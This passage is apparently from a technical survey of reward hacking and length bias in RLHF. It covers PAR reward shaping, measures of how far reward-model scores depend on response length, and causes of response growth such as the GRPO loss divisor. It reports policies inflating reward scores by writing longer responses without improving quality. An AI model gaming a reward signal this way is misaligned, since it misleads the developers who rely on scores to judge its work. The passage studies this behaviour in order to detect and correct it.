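Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the hard limit with a smooth one. Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving the responses. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares each response with a reference response that the starting policy wrote for the same prompt:

reward = σ(score − reference score),

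where σ is the sigmoid function. With several references, the reward is the average of the results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference.

| Score minus reference score | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR reward | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The first point of score above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, while the fifth adds only 0.01. The policy therefore learns quickly at first and then gains less and less from raising the score further. The subtraction cancels the prompt's offset b(x) exactly but not the scale, so a reward model with more widely spread scores reaches the flat part of the curve sooner.

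The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model that ranked 70% of test pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 against the starting policy, whose win rate is therefore 50%.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
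| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to one running standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a high reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled to 0–1 by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Running normalisation and running clipping did not prevent the collapse. Both use statistics that are updated from the policy's scores, so when the policy learns to inflate its scores, the mean and the upper limit rise too. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped the raw score at a fixed value instead, and lower caps reduced reward hacking.

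The table exaggerates PAR's advantage over a well-tuned run. The KL coefficient β was only 0.005, and in another test, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate with unshaped scores. PAR strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward because the sigmoid shrinks small differences in score, which acts like multiplying β. The factor is 4 where the sigmoid is steepest and 22 at 3 points above the reference. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each method. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less.

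Other tests support that narrower claim. PAR's win rate held up over two epochs, while the win rates of min-max scaling and a method that averages several reward models declined. PAR worked about as well with one reference per prompt as with ten. A sigmoid without the reference did much worse, probably because many scores started on a flat part of the curve.

The reward model's predicted preference also matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, then became unreliable. A predicted preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference. Above that score, PAR's reward can rise by at most 0.2, while a raw score has no limit.

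On the HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences, PPO with raw scores collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either. PAR helped less under GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores, while with PAR it ended at 62%. For Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than PAR (84% against 81%).

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's value function, which large rewards can destabilise and which GRPO doesn't have. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which largely undoes the bound. For example, three responses that score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference get PAR rewards of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. The division turns these small gaps into advantages of −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for the raw scores. A developer who wants a bound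 to restrain GRPO should therefore leave out the division or use the standard deviation of the whole batch.

### What a bound prevents and what it discards

A bound stops a single extreme score from dominating an update or the value function's loss. It also limits how far the KL-regularised optimum can move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum cannot multiply any response's probability by more than e^(1/β). This factor is 7.4 when β is 0.5, but e²⁰⁰ at the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used. A limit that large has no practical effect, so the protection in their runs must have come from the flattening of the reward during training.

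Bounding the reward does not correct the reward model's ranking. If the model scores a padded answer above a concise one, the padded answer still has the higher PAR reward. Bounding reduces how much the policy gains from very high scores, whether they come from length or quality.

Hard clipping gives all scores beyond the threshold the same value. A sigmoid keeps the order but makes the gaps between high scores so small that noise can hide them. Late in training, when most responses beat the reference, the reward may therefore barely distinguish good responses from excellent ones. Replacing the references with responses from a better policy would restore the gaps, but it would also allow the score to keep rising.

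The sigmoid also changes how training rewards risk. A policy that always scores 1 point above the reference receives a reward of 0.73. A policy that scores 4 points above it half the time and 1 point below it the other half has a higher average score, 1.5, but receives an average reward of only 0.63, so PAR favours the consistent policy. That is sensible if the highest scores are usually errors, but it discourages the policy from attempting difficult answers that sometimes turn out much better.

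## Measuring how far scores depend on response length

Scaling and bounding the scores can't remove a length bias, so a developer who wants to correct one first needs to measure how strong it is. The common measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scores. Most need only the lengths and scores already stored in the audit set.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it also detects a consistent rise that isn't linear. A plot in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) shows that scores tend to rise with length across 4,000 responses from a supervised fine-tuned model. Pooling responses to different prompts, as this plot does, can hide or reverse the relation that matters for training.

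Of the eight responses in the earlier example, those to prompt A have 50 to 200 tokens and score 4 to 6, while those to prompt B have 250 to 400 tokens and score 0 to 2.

| Responses | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, pooled | −0.67 | −0.55 |
| Prompt A only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Prompt B only | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On each prompt, longer responses score higher. The pooled correlation is negative only because prompt B has both longer responses and lower scores. Covariance, the numerator of the Pearson correlation, splits into within-prompt and between-prompt parts, as variance does. Here the parts are 37.5 and −200, for a total of −162.5.

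**The policy responds to the within-prompt correlation.** Suppose that it starts with the four responses to each prompt equally likely, and that β is 1. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, the mean length rises from 125 to 160 tokens on prompt A and from 325 to 360 on prompt B. A developer who trusted the pooled figure of −0.67 would have expected shorter responses. When β is large, the change in mean length on a prompt x is approximately

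Cov(score, length | x) / β,

which contains nothing about other prompts.

The pooled correlation also depends on the arbitrary offsets b(x). Adding 4 to every score on prompt B changes the correlation from −0.67 to +0.46, although the optimal policy stays the same.

Normalising with a fixed mean and standard deviation changes neither correlation, because

corr(a·score + c, length) = corr(score, length)

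for any positive a and any c. Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt does change the pooled correlation, but the within-prompt correlations stay at 0.95.

A developer computes the within-prompt figure by averaging the correlations from each prompt, leaving out prompts where all the scores or all the lengths are the same. With eight responses per prompt, each correlation has a standard error of almost 0.4 when the true value is zero, and averaging over 500 prompts reduces this to about 0.02. Confidence intervals should be calculated by resampling whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

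The slope shows how many points the score rises per extra token, which a correlation doesn't. In the example, the slope is 0.012 points per token on both prompts, so an extra 100 tokens adds 1.2 points, or 1.7 within-prompt standard deviations. A high correlation matters less when the slope is tiny, at least for algorithms that don't divide by each group's standard deviation.

The within-prompt correlation also can't distinguish padding from useful detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that the right correlation may not be zero, since people often prefer thorough answers and sometimes ask for long ones. If human ratings of the same responses are available, their correlation with length is a better target than zero. On problems with checkable answers, a developer can compute the correlation among correct responses only, to hold at least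 correctness fixed.

### Always choosing the longer response

Earlier researchers had noticed that RLHF makes responses longer but, according to Singhal and colleagues (2023), largely dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, calculated the Pearson correlation between length and reward score for each prompt, and averaged the results across prompts. They also measured how often the preferred response in each dataset was the longer one.

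| Dataset | Within-prompt correlation | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy of choosing the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 70% | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 80% | 63.1% |

The reward model trained on WebGPT was less than 6 percentage points more accurate than a rule that only counts tokens. The rule's accuracy depends only on the preference data, so it doesn't show how far the reward model's scores depend on length. Of the three datasets, WebGPT's preferences favour longer responses the least, but the reward model trained on it had the highest correlation between score and length.

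A variant of this test measures the reward model itself. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) divided *RewardBench* pairs by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter. A reward model that relies on length should do worse on pairs where the shorter response is preferred.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred |
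|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3, 8B) | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| GRM (Gemma 2, 2B) | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1, 70B) | 96.7% | 95.7% |

The 17-point gap for FsfairX is unlikely to come from differences in difficulty unrelated to length, since the other two reward models do about equally well on both groups of pairs.

The result also depends on the benchmark. RM-Bench varies response style so that the correct response is the more elaborate one on its easy split and the less elaborate one on its hard split. INF-ORM scored 92.8% on the easy split and 52.4% on the hard one, even though its gap on RewardBench was only 1 point. Elaborate responses differ in formatting as well as length, so RM-Bench can't show which of the two lowered the hard-split score.

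### Scores by length bucket

Grouping responses into length buckets and plotting each bucket's average score can reveal patterns that a correlation misses. Suppose that responses of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens to one prompt score 0, 2, 3, 2 and 0. Both correlations are zero, but a policy that usually writes 100 tokens would learn to write more. The plot would show the peak at 300 tokens. Because the buckets mix responses to different prompts, the plot will have the same fault as the pooled correlation unless each prompt's mean score and mean length are subtracted first.

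Singhal and colleagues used buckets of 20 tokens to estimate how much of the improvement in score during training came from something other than length. They called this the non-length reward gain (NRG):

NRG = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (mean score after training in bucket b − mean score before training in bucket b).

Here n_b is the number of responses in bucket b, counting those from before and after training, and N is the total. Dividing NRG by the overall rise in score gives the share of the gain that length doesn't explain.

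For example, suppose the starting policy writes 80 short responses that average 1 point and 20 long ones that average 3, for a mean of 1.4. After training, it writes 20 short ones that average 1.1 and 80 long ones that average 3.1, for a mean of 2.7. The mean has risen by 1.3, but only by 0.1 within each length bucket. NRG is therefore 0.1, or 8% of the total gain.

| Dataset | Total gain in score | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
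|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement came from writing longer responses. The share that didn't come from length was higher on Stack, but the starting policy's responses on that dataset were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain by lengthening them. The higher share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Stack's reward model was better.

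These shares are rough because response lengths before and after training barely overlapped on WebGPT and Stack, leaving few buckets to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore also calculated the shares for their runs with the tripled KL coefficient, where the non-length share was 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is several times higher than the earlier estimate but still small.

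NRG also attributes to length the effects of other changes that come with it. If the policy learns to add a useful example to each answer, the answers move to a longer bucket and the gain counts as a length effect. NRG requires a trained policy, so it can't be part of the checks before training, although a short trial run would be enough to compute it.

### Longest-of-N and a length-only reward

Another way to judge a reward model is to compare it with a rule that only counts tokens. Longest-of-N samples N responses to each prompt and keeps the longest. On the audit set, a developer can compare its scores with those of best-of-N:

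(score of the longest − mean score) / (highest score − mean score),

with the numerator and denominator each averaged over prompts. A value of 1 means that selecting by length gains as much as selecting by score. That is the case in the two-prompt example, where the longest response to each prompt also has the highest score. If lengths and scores follow a joint bell curve with the same spread on every prompt, the expected ratio equals the within-prompt correlation. A large difference between the two suggests a curved relation or a few extreme responses.

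Singhal and colleagues used longest-of-8 to test whether their AI judges simply favoured long responses. They also trained policies with PPO on a reward that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. A response of 156 tokens earns 1 and a response of 78 tokens earns 0.5. The table gives win rates against the starting policy, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

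| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward nearly matched the learned reward model on WebGPT and slightly exceeded it on the other two datasets. A 58% win rate against the starting policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything about quality from a reward model.

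Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, responses from the length-only policy were shorter than those from longest-of-8 but won more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Win rates on both datasets were lower without the penalty, which fits this explanation, although the responses produced without it were also much longer.

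The experiment didn't compare the two PPO policies directly, and equal win rates against a third policy don't mean they are equally good. It shows a weakness in the reward models and in the evaluation but doesn't separate the two.

### Rewriting the same content at a different length

All the measures so far compare responses that may differ in quality as well as length. To isolate the effect of length, a developer can have a language model rewrite each response to be longer or shorter without changing anything else, then compare the scores. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses rewrites of the preferred responses from 300 *RewardBench 2* pairs to check whether the reward model consistently favours the longer of two versions with the same content.

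Rewriting a response to make it longer tends to change other features too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. If a reward model scores responses with typos lower, comparing an original with its longer rewrite will overstate the effect of length.

Their solution is to rewrite twice and never score the original. They lengthen a short response, then shorten the result again. For a long response, they do the reverse. The estimated effect of length is the average of

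score of the longer rewrite − score of the shorter rewrite.

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so its habitual corrections should cancel.

One of their examples is a loosely written answer about the history of first-person shooter games. ArmoRM gave the original a score of 0.117, a longer rewrite 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. Comparing the longer rewrite with the original gives a length effect of 0.038, but comparing it with the shortened version gives only 0.007. In this case, about four fifths of the apparent effect came from tidying up the prose.

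Reber and colleagues tested the method on a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on length. They selected sets of film reviews with increasingly strong correlations between length and positive sentiment. As the correlation rose, the simple difference in average score between long and short reviews grew and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

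For several leading reward models, the double-rewrite estimates of the length effect were much smaller than the simple differences. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of measurement. This claim is too general, because the simple difference they used pools responses across prompts. Their result doesn't overturn the within-prompt correlations or the growth in length that Singhal and colleagues observed during training.

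The method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes are the same in both directions, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of length. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model is likely to add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, so the difference in content doesn't cancel.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same double-rewriting method to compare reward models and AI judges with people. They rewrote answers to 100 questions and collected three human judgements of each pair. The models preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time. But in the paper's example, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress, while the verbose one adds jogging, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so a reader could reasonably prefer it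 for its content.

Human judgements help with this problem because they show how often people also prefer the longer version. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use the human preference rate as the target, not 50%. They also count how often a model disagrees with the human majority on individual pairs, since the model and people can prefer the longer version equally often but still disagree on many pairs. Across length and four other features, such as jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs.

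Double rewriting is cheap compared with a training run. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice. Reading some of the rewrites is still worthwhile, since no automatic check confirms that the content stayed the same.

### Current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five reward models in several of these ways. Four are recent models at or near the top of the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The table gives pooled Spearman correlations on *RewardBench 2* and average within-prompt Pearson correlations on AlpacaEval's prompts and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The within-prompt correlations use 64 responses to each prompt, written by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

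| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 (95% interval) | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 (0.597 to 0.624) | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 (0.447 to 0.482) | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 (0.350 to 0.389) | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 (0.275 to 0.316) | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 (0.247 to 0.289) | 0.134 | 0.022 |

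The pooled correlations suggest a moderate to strong preference for length in every model, but the within-prompt correlations for the four recent models are close to zero, and the one for AllenAI-Llama-8B changes sign. The ranking also changes. Skywork-Llama-8B has the lowest pooled correlation but the highest within-prompt correlation of the recent models on AlpacaEval.

These columns use different responses and different kinds of correlation, but the gap also appears when both are the same. On the AlpacaEval responses, the average size of the correlation was 0.316 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts. A correction fitted to pooled scores cut the pooled correlation to 0.037 but left the within-prompt correlation at 0.116. Fein and colleagues point out that best-of-N chooses only among responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one there too.

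A within-prompt correlation of about 0.1 is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. Their study used different prompts and policies, and either difference could have raised its figures. Better reward models may not be the main reason for the gap, since the older DeBERTa model also has a correlation of only 0.168 on AlpacaEval.

Even a small correlation between length and score can affect response length. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.134 makes the highest-scoring of 64 responses about 0.3 standard deviations longer than average. Training repeats this push towards longer responses at every step, starting from responses that may already have grown longer.

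*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.533 between score and length on RM-Bench for a reward model trained in the standard way from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation was this high even though the preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). The best of the debiased reward models tested still had a correlation of 0.468, which reduces the variance shared with length from 28% to 22%. It is unclear how much of the remaining correlation would affect a policy, because these figures pool responses across prompts.

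Rewriting tests show that some recent reward models are biased against long responses. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct answers to GSM8K problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They then measured how often each reward model scored the expanded answers above incorrect ones of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Accuracy with concise correct answers | Accuracy with verbose correct answers |
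|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance until the correct answers were made longer. The same change made the four recent models 7.5 to 25 percentage points less accurate. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. Because the answers went through the rewriter only once, other changes, including new mistakes, could account for part of the drop.

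The within-prompt correlations on GSM8K did not show this penalty, since they were within 0.03 of zero for all four recent models. They cover only the lengths that one policy wrote, whereas the rewrites nearly tripled the length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models markedly prefer shorter responses on mathematical reasoning. That result comes from average scores at each length, so longer solutions may have scored lower partly because they belonged to harder problems.

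## Why responses grow longer under training

Responses can grow longer during training because the reward model scores long answers too highly, because longer answers really are better, or because the training code divides each response's loss by its length. Each cause needs a different remedy. Retraining the reward model to ignore length won't help if the loss calculation is the cause, and it removes useful detail if people wanted the longer answers.

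### How reward models come to overrate length

Preference data favour longer responses only mildly, with the longer response preferred in 55.7% to 63.1% of pairs in Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, but reward models often favour them more strongly. The table covers two reward models trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH), from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, and one trained on WebGPT, from Bu, Huo and colleagues' *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025).

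| Reward model | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred | People choose the longer | Reward model chooses the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58% | 65% |
| Gemma2-9B, HH | 80.9% | 47.6% | 58% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B, WebGPT | 80.6% | 35.8% | 59% | 74% |

The last column follows from the other three, and the 59% follows from the WebGPT model's overall accuracy of 62.2%.

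Some exaggeration of the preference for length would occur even with a well-calibrated reward model. Suppose that responses are either long or short, that people prefer the long one in 55.7% of pairs, and that the reward model can learn nothing else. Its loss is lowest when it scores the long response ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23 points higher, which correctly expresses a mild preference. But ranking responses by these scores puts the long one first every time, and training has nearly the same effect. At the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long response by about 300. If the two responses start out equally likely, the long one ends up with 99.7% of the probability.

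A reward model that also learned a lot about quality would weaken this effect, but Singhal and colleagues' analysis of training suggests that theirs learned little. For each training pair, they tracked the reward model's confidence, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and averaged it over all epochs after the first. Most averages were close to zero, so the reward models never learned to separate most pairs.

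They then grouped the pairs by the reward model's confidence in the preferred response, and found that the share of pairs in which that response was longer rose steadily with confidence. The preferred response was usually longer when the model was confidently right and usually shorter when it was confidently wrong. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, where length also explained more of the policy's gain in score than on the other datasets.

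Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, which length alone sorts correctly, has a disproportionate influence on the reward model. The pairs that the model confidently gets wrong support this, because it had trained on their labels and still ranked them by length. But the analysis can't prove where the bias began, because any reward model whose scores correlate strongly with length would show much the same pattern, whether it learned the bias from easy pairs or inherited it from the pretrained language model.

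Balancing the data by length is a more direct test. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for any given length difference, the preferred response was the longer one about half the time. The within-prompt length correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The imbalance therefore seems to explain most of the bias on WebGPT and Stack, although the balanced WebGPT model was only 52.6% accurate and so had learned little of anything. In RLCD, a language model wrote the rejected responses after being given instructions such as "be unhelpful", and the preferred and rejected responses may differ in some other feature that correlates with length.

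PPO with the balanced Stack reward model shortened the average response from 203 tokens to 148, and AI judges preferred the shorter responses in 57% of comparisons. The same PPO procedure with the ordinary reward model had raised the average to 257 tokens, so the reward model must have caused the growth on Stack. When Singhal and colleagues kept the reward model and changed PPO instead, every run that trained successfully still produced longer responses than the starting policy.

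### When longer answers are better

Longer answers often contain more information, which should raise their score from a reward model. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of length from that of information. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts in several styles, then used it to compare each version with its ordinary answers.

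Pasting the ordinary answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse than the ordinary ones, but answers that covered the topic more thoroughly won. Human judges also preferred the detailed version to the ordinary one in 61.6% of comparisons, and the concise version in only 10.8%.

These results show that length alone is not enough to win, but they don't rule out a bias towards subtler padding. A judge could penalise a fault as obvious as repeating the same answer three times and still reward a few needless sentences.

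Ten public reward models all gave detailed answers the highest average score, ordinary answers the next highest and concise answers the lowest. Hu, Song and colleagues call this length bias, but the human judges ranked the three versions in the same order. When the human win rates are converted to log-odds, the gap between concise and ordinary answers is 4.5 times the gap between ordinary and detailed ones. The ratio was smaller for nine of the ten reward models, so those nine may overvalue extra detail in an answer that is already full, although average scores and win rates are only roughly comparable.

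Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the prompt. A request to "explain to me like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer than a question about what gives garlic its spice. They found that the correlation between human ratings and length varied across four online forums, on topics from baking to legal advice.

They also report that suppressing length lowered accuracy on WebGPT from 62.2% to 59.1% with balanced data, and to 57.9% with *ODIN*'s separate outputs for quality and length. They attribute the drop to "length-sensitive" questions, but they counted a question as length-sensitive if people had preferred the longer response. Any method that reduces the influence of length is likely to lose accuracy on such pairs, whether or not the prompt called for a long answer.

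Preference labels don't show why people chose the longer response. They may have valued its content or taken its length as a sign of effort, and a reward model that learns to favour responses for either reason will match the labels.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid this ambiguity. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained small reasoning models with different length penalties. Accuracy usually rose with average answer length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 problems of the AIME mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, but 19.5% when it had no length penalty and used more than 12,000. On the harder 2025 problems, its accuracy was still rising at the longest lengths tested.

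### How the loss can lengthen wrong answers

Responses can also grow when a verifier supplies the rewards and no reward model is involved. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace part of this growth to GRPO's loss. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, averages the loss over the tokens of that response, and then averages over the group. Each token's weight is therefore proportional to

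advantage / number of tokens in the response.

A long wrong answer spreads its penalty over many tokens, so training discourages it less than a short wrong answer. Among right answers, the same division favours the short ones. Take a group with one right answer of 250 tokens and two wrong ones of 100 and 400:

| Response | Advantage | Divided by own length | Divided by a constant 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
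| Right, 250 tokens | 1.41 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.71 | −0.0071 | −0.0028 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.71 | −0.0018 | −0.0028 |

Suppose a tabular policy starts with these three answers equally likely. With the constant divisor, the first update lowers the probability of both wrong answers equally and leaves the average length unchanged. With GRPO's divisor, the update penalises the 100-token answer four times as heavily as the 400-token one, so the average length rises.

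Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, uses a constant divisor and also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation. They tested it on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising, so some of the growth probably helped. After progress slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. The experiment changed two things at once, but the standard deviation is the same for every response in a group, so dividing by it can't by itself favour longer responses.

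Liu and colleagues found the same division as in GRPO in five open implementations of PPO, including those in TRL and OpenRLHF. Singhal and colleagues trained with TRL, so the loss may have added to the growth they observed. The loss can't have been decisive on Stack, where responses became shorter once the reward model changed.

Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it minor in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. In the tabular case, these contributions cancel exactly if right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths. *R²PO* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left right answers at 212, but the test covered only 100 questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer responses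 when it learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned from right answers alone.

The effect seems to be larger when response lengths vary widely. Nohara and colleagues found that dividing by each response's length left wrong answers much longer than right ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, while a model already trained to imitate long reasoning stayed stable. The lengths of responses to the same prompt, relative to their mean, varied more than twice as much in the base model as in the other model.

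Later papers disagree about the remedy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averages the loss over all tokens in the group, which gives tokens in long and short responses equal weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes length growth to this averaging and recommends averaging within each response first, the step that Dr. GRPO removes. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on training a trillion-parameter model, also attributes length growth to the token-level loss and reports that responses kept growing even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly.

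That observation shows that responses can grow under equal token weights, but not that equal weights cause the growth. Equal weights give long answers more total influence than short ones, whether the answers are right or wrong. Liu and colleagues show that summing over tokens without dividing by length gives the correct gradient of the average reward.

Weighting all tokens equally has a different drawback, which is that longer responses get more influence. If wrong answers average 600 tokens and right ones 200, a typical wrong answer has three times the influence of a typical right one with an advantage of the same size. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, found that this imbalance was associated with less stable training. Averaging over all tokens tended to work better for a model whose response lengths varied widely, while averaging within each response tended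 to work better for a model whose wrong answers were much longer than its right ones. But peak accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points in all four comparisons, and two models are too few to establish a rule. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes that Dr. GRPO reduces length bias but makes gradients noisier.

GRPO's division by response length also affects training with a reward model, where responses that score below the group's average take the place of wrong answers. On prompt A from the earlier example, the 50-token response has an advantage of −1.41 and the 200-token one has 1.41. After the division, training discourages the short response four times as strongly as it encourages the long one. The loss and the reward model's learned bias both push the policy away from short responses.

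### Telling the causes apart

The following observations help to separate the causes. Several can be present at once.

| Observation | Reward model overrates length | Longer answers are better | Loss favours long, low-scoring responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores after padding that adds no information | Rise | Stay level or fall | Not informative |
| Human preference for longer responses on the audit set | Weaker than the reward model's | About as strong | Not informative |
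| Growth in a trial run with a constant divisor | Continues | Continues | Slows or stops |
| Responses that grow most on a given prompt | High-scoring ones | High-scoring ones | Low-scoring ones |

The last comparison needs the starting policy's responses to the same prompts as a baseline. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong across six benchmarks, even when they were well short of the length limit. A length gap between right and wrong answers is therefore normal, and only a widening gap suggests that the loss is a cause. Reasoning and final answers also need separate length measurements, because reasoning that the reward model doesn't score can grow unchecked, as it did in *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

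*What Broke & Why* offers a quicker rule, which is to suspect the loss when length rises and accuracy stays flat. But a biased reward model produces the same pattern, and flat accuracy doesn't always mean that the extra length is useless. In Nohara and colleagues' runs, a model's most common answer to each problem kept getting more accurate as responses lengthened, even after the accuracy of single answers had levelled off.

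The divisor is the easiest cause to test because replacing it with a constant takes only a small code change and no new labels. A constant near the current average length keeps the updates at a similar size, so a change in the effective learning rate doesn't confound the comparison. If responses keep growing, the padding test and the human comparisons show how much of the reward model's preference for length to remove, which may not be all of it.

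## Length penalties added to the reward

A length penalty leaves the reward model alone and charges the policy for every token it writes:

reward = score − α × length.

Here α is the number of points subtracted from the score for each token. If α is 0.01, adding 100 tokens increases the penalised reward only if it raises the score by more than 1 point.

In the earlier example, scores on prompt A rise by 0.012 points per token. Setting α to 0.012 removes that trend exactly and changes the scores from 4, 5, 5 and 6 to 3.4, 3.8, 3.2 and 3.6. The 100-token response now ranks first instead of the 200-token one. But the variance of the scores falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and if most of the remaining variance is reward-model error, the policy can learn little from it.

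### Penalties with one price for all prompts

The right α depends on the scale of the scores, which differs widely between reward models. Singhal and colleagues therefore tied the price to the spread of the scores:

reward = score + (1 − length/N) × σ.

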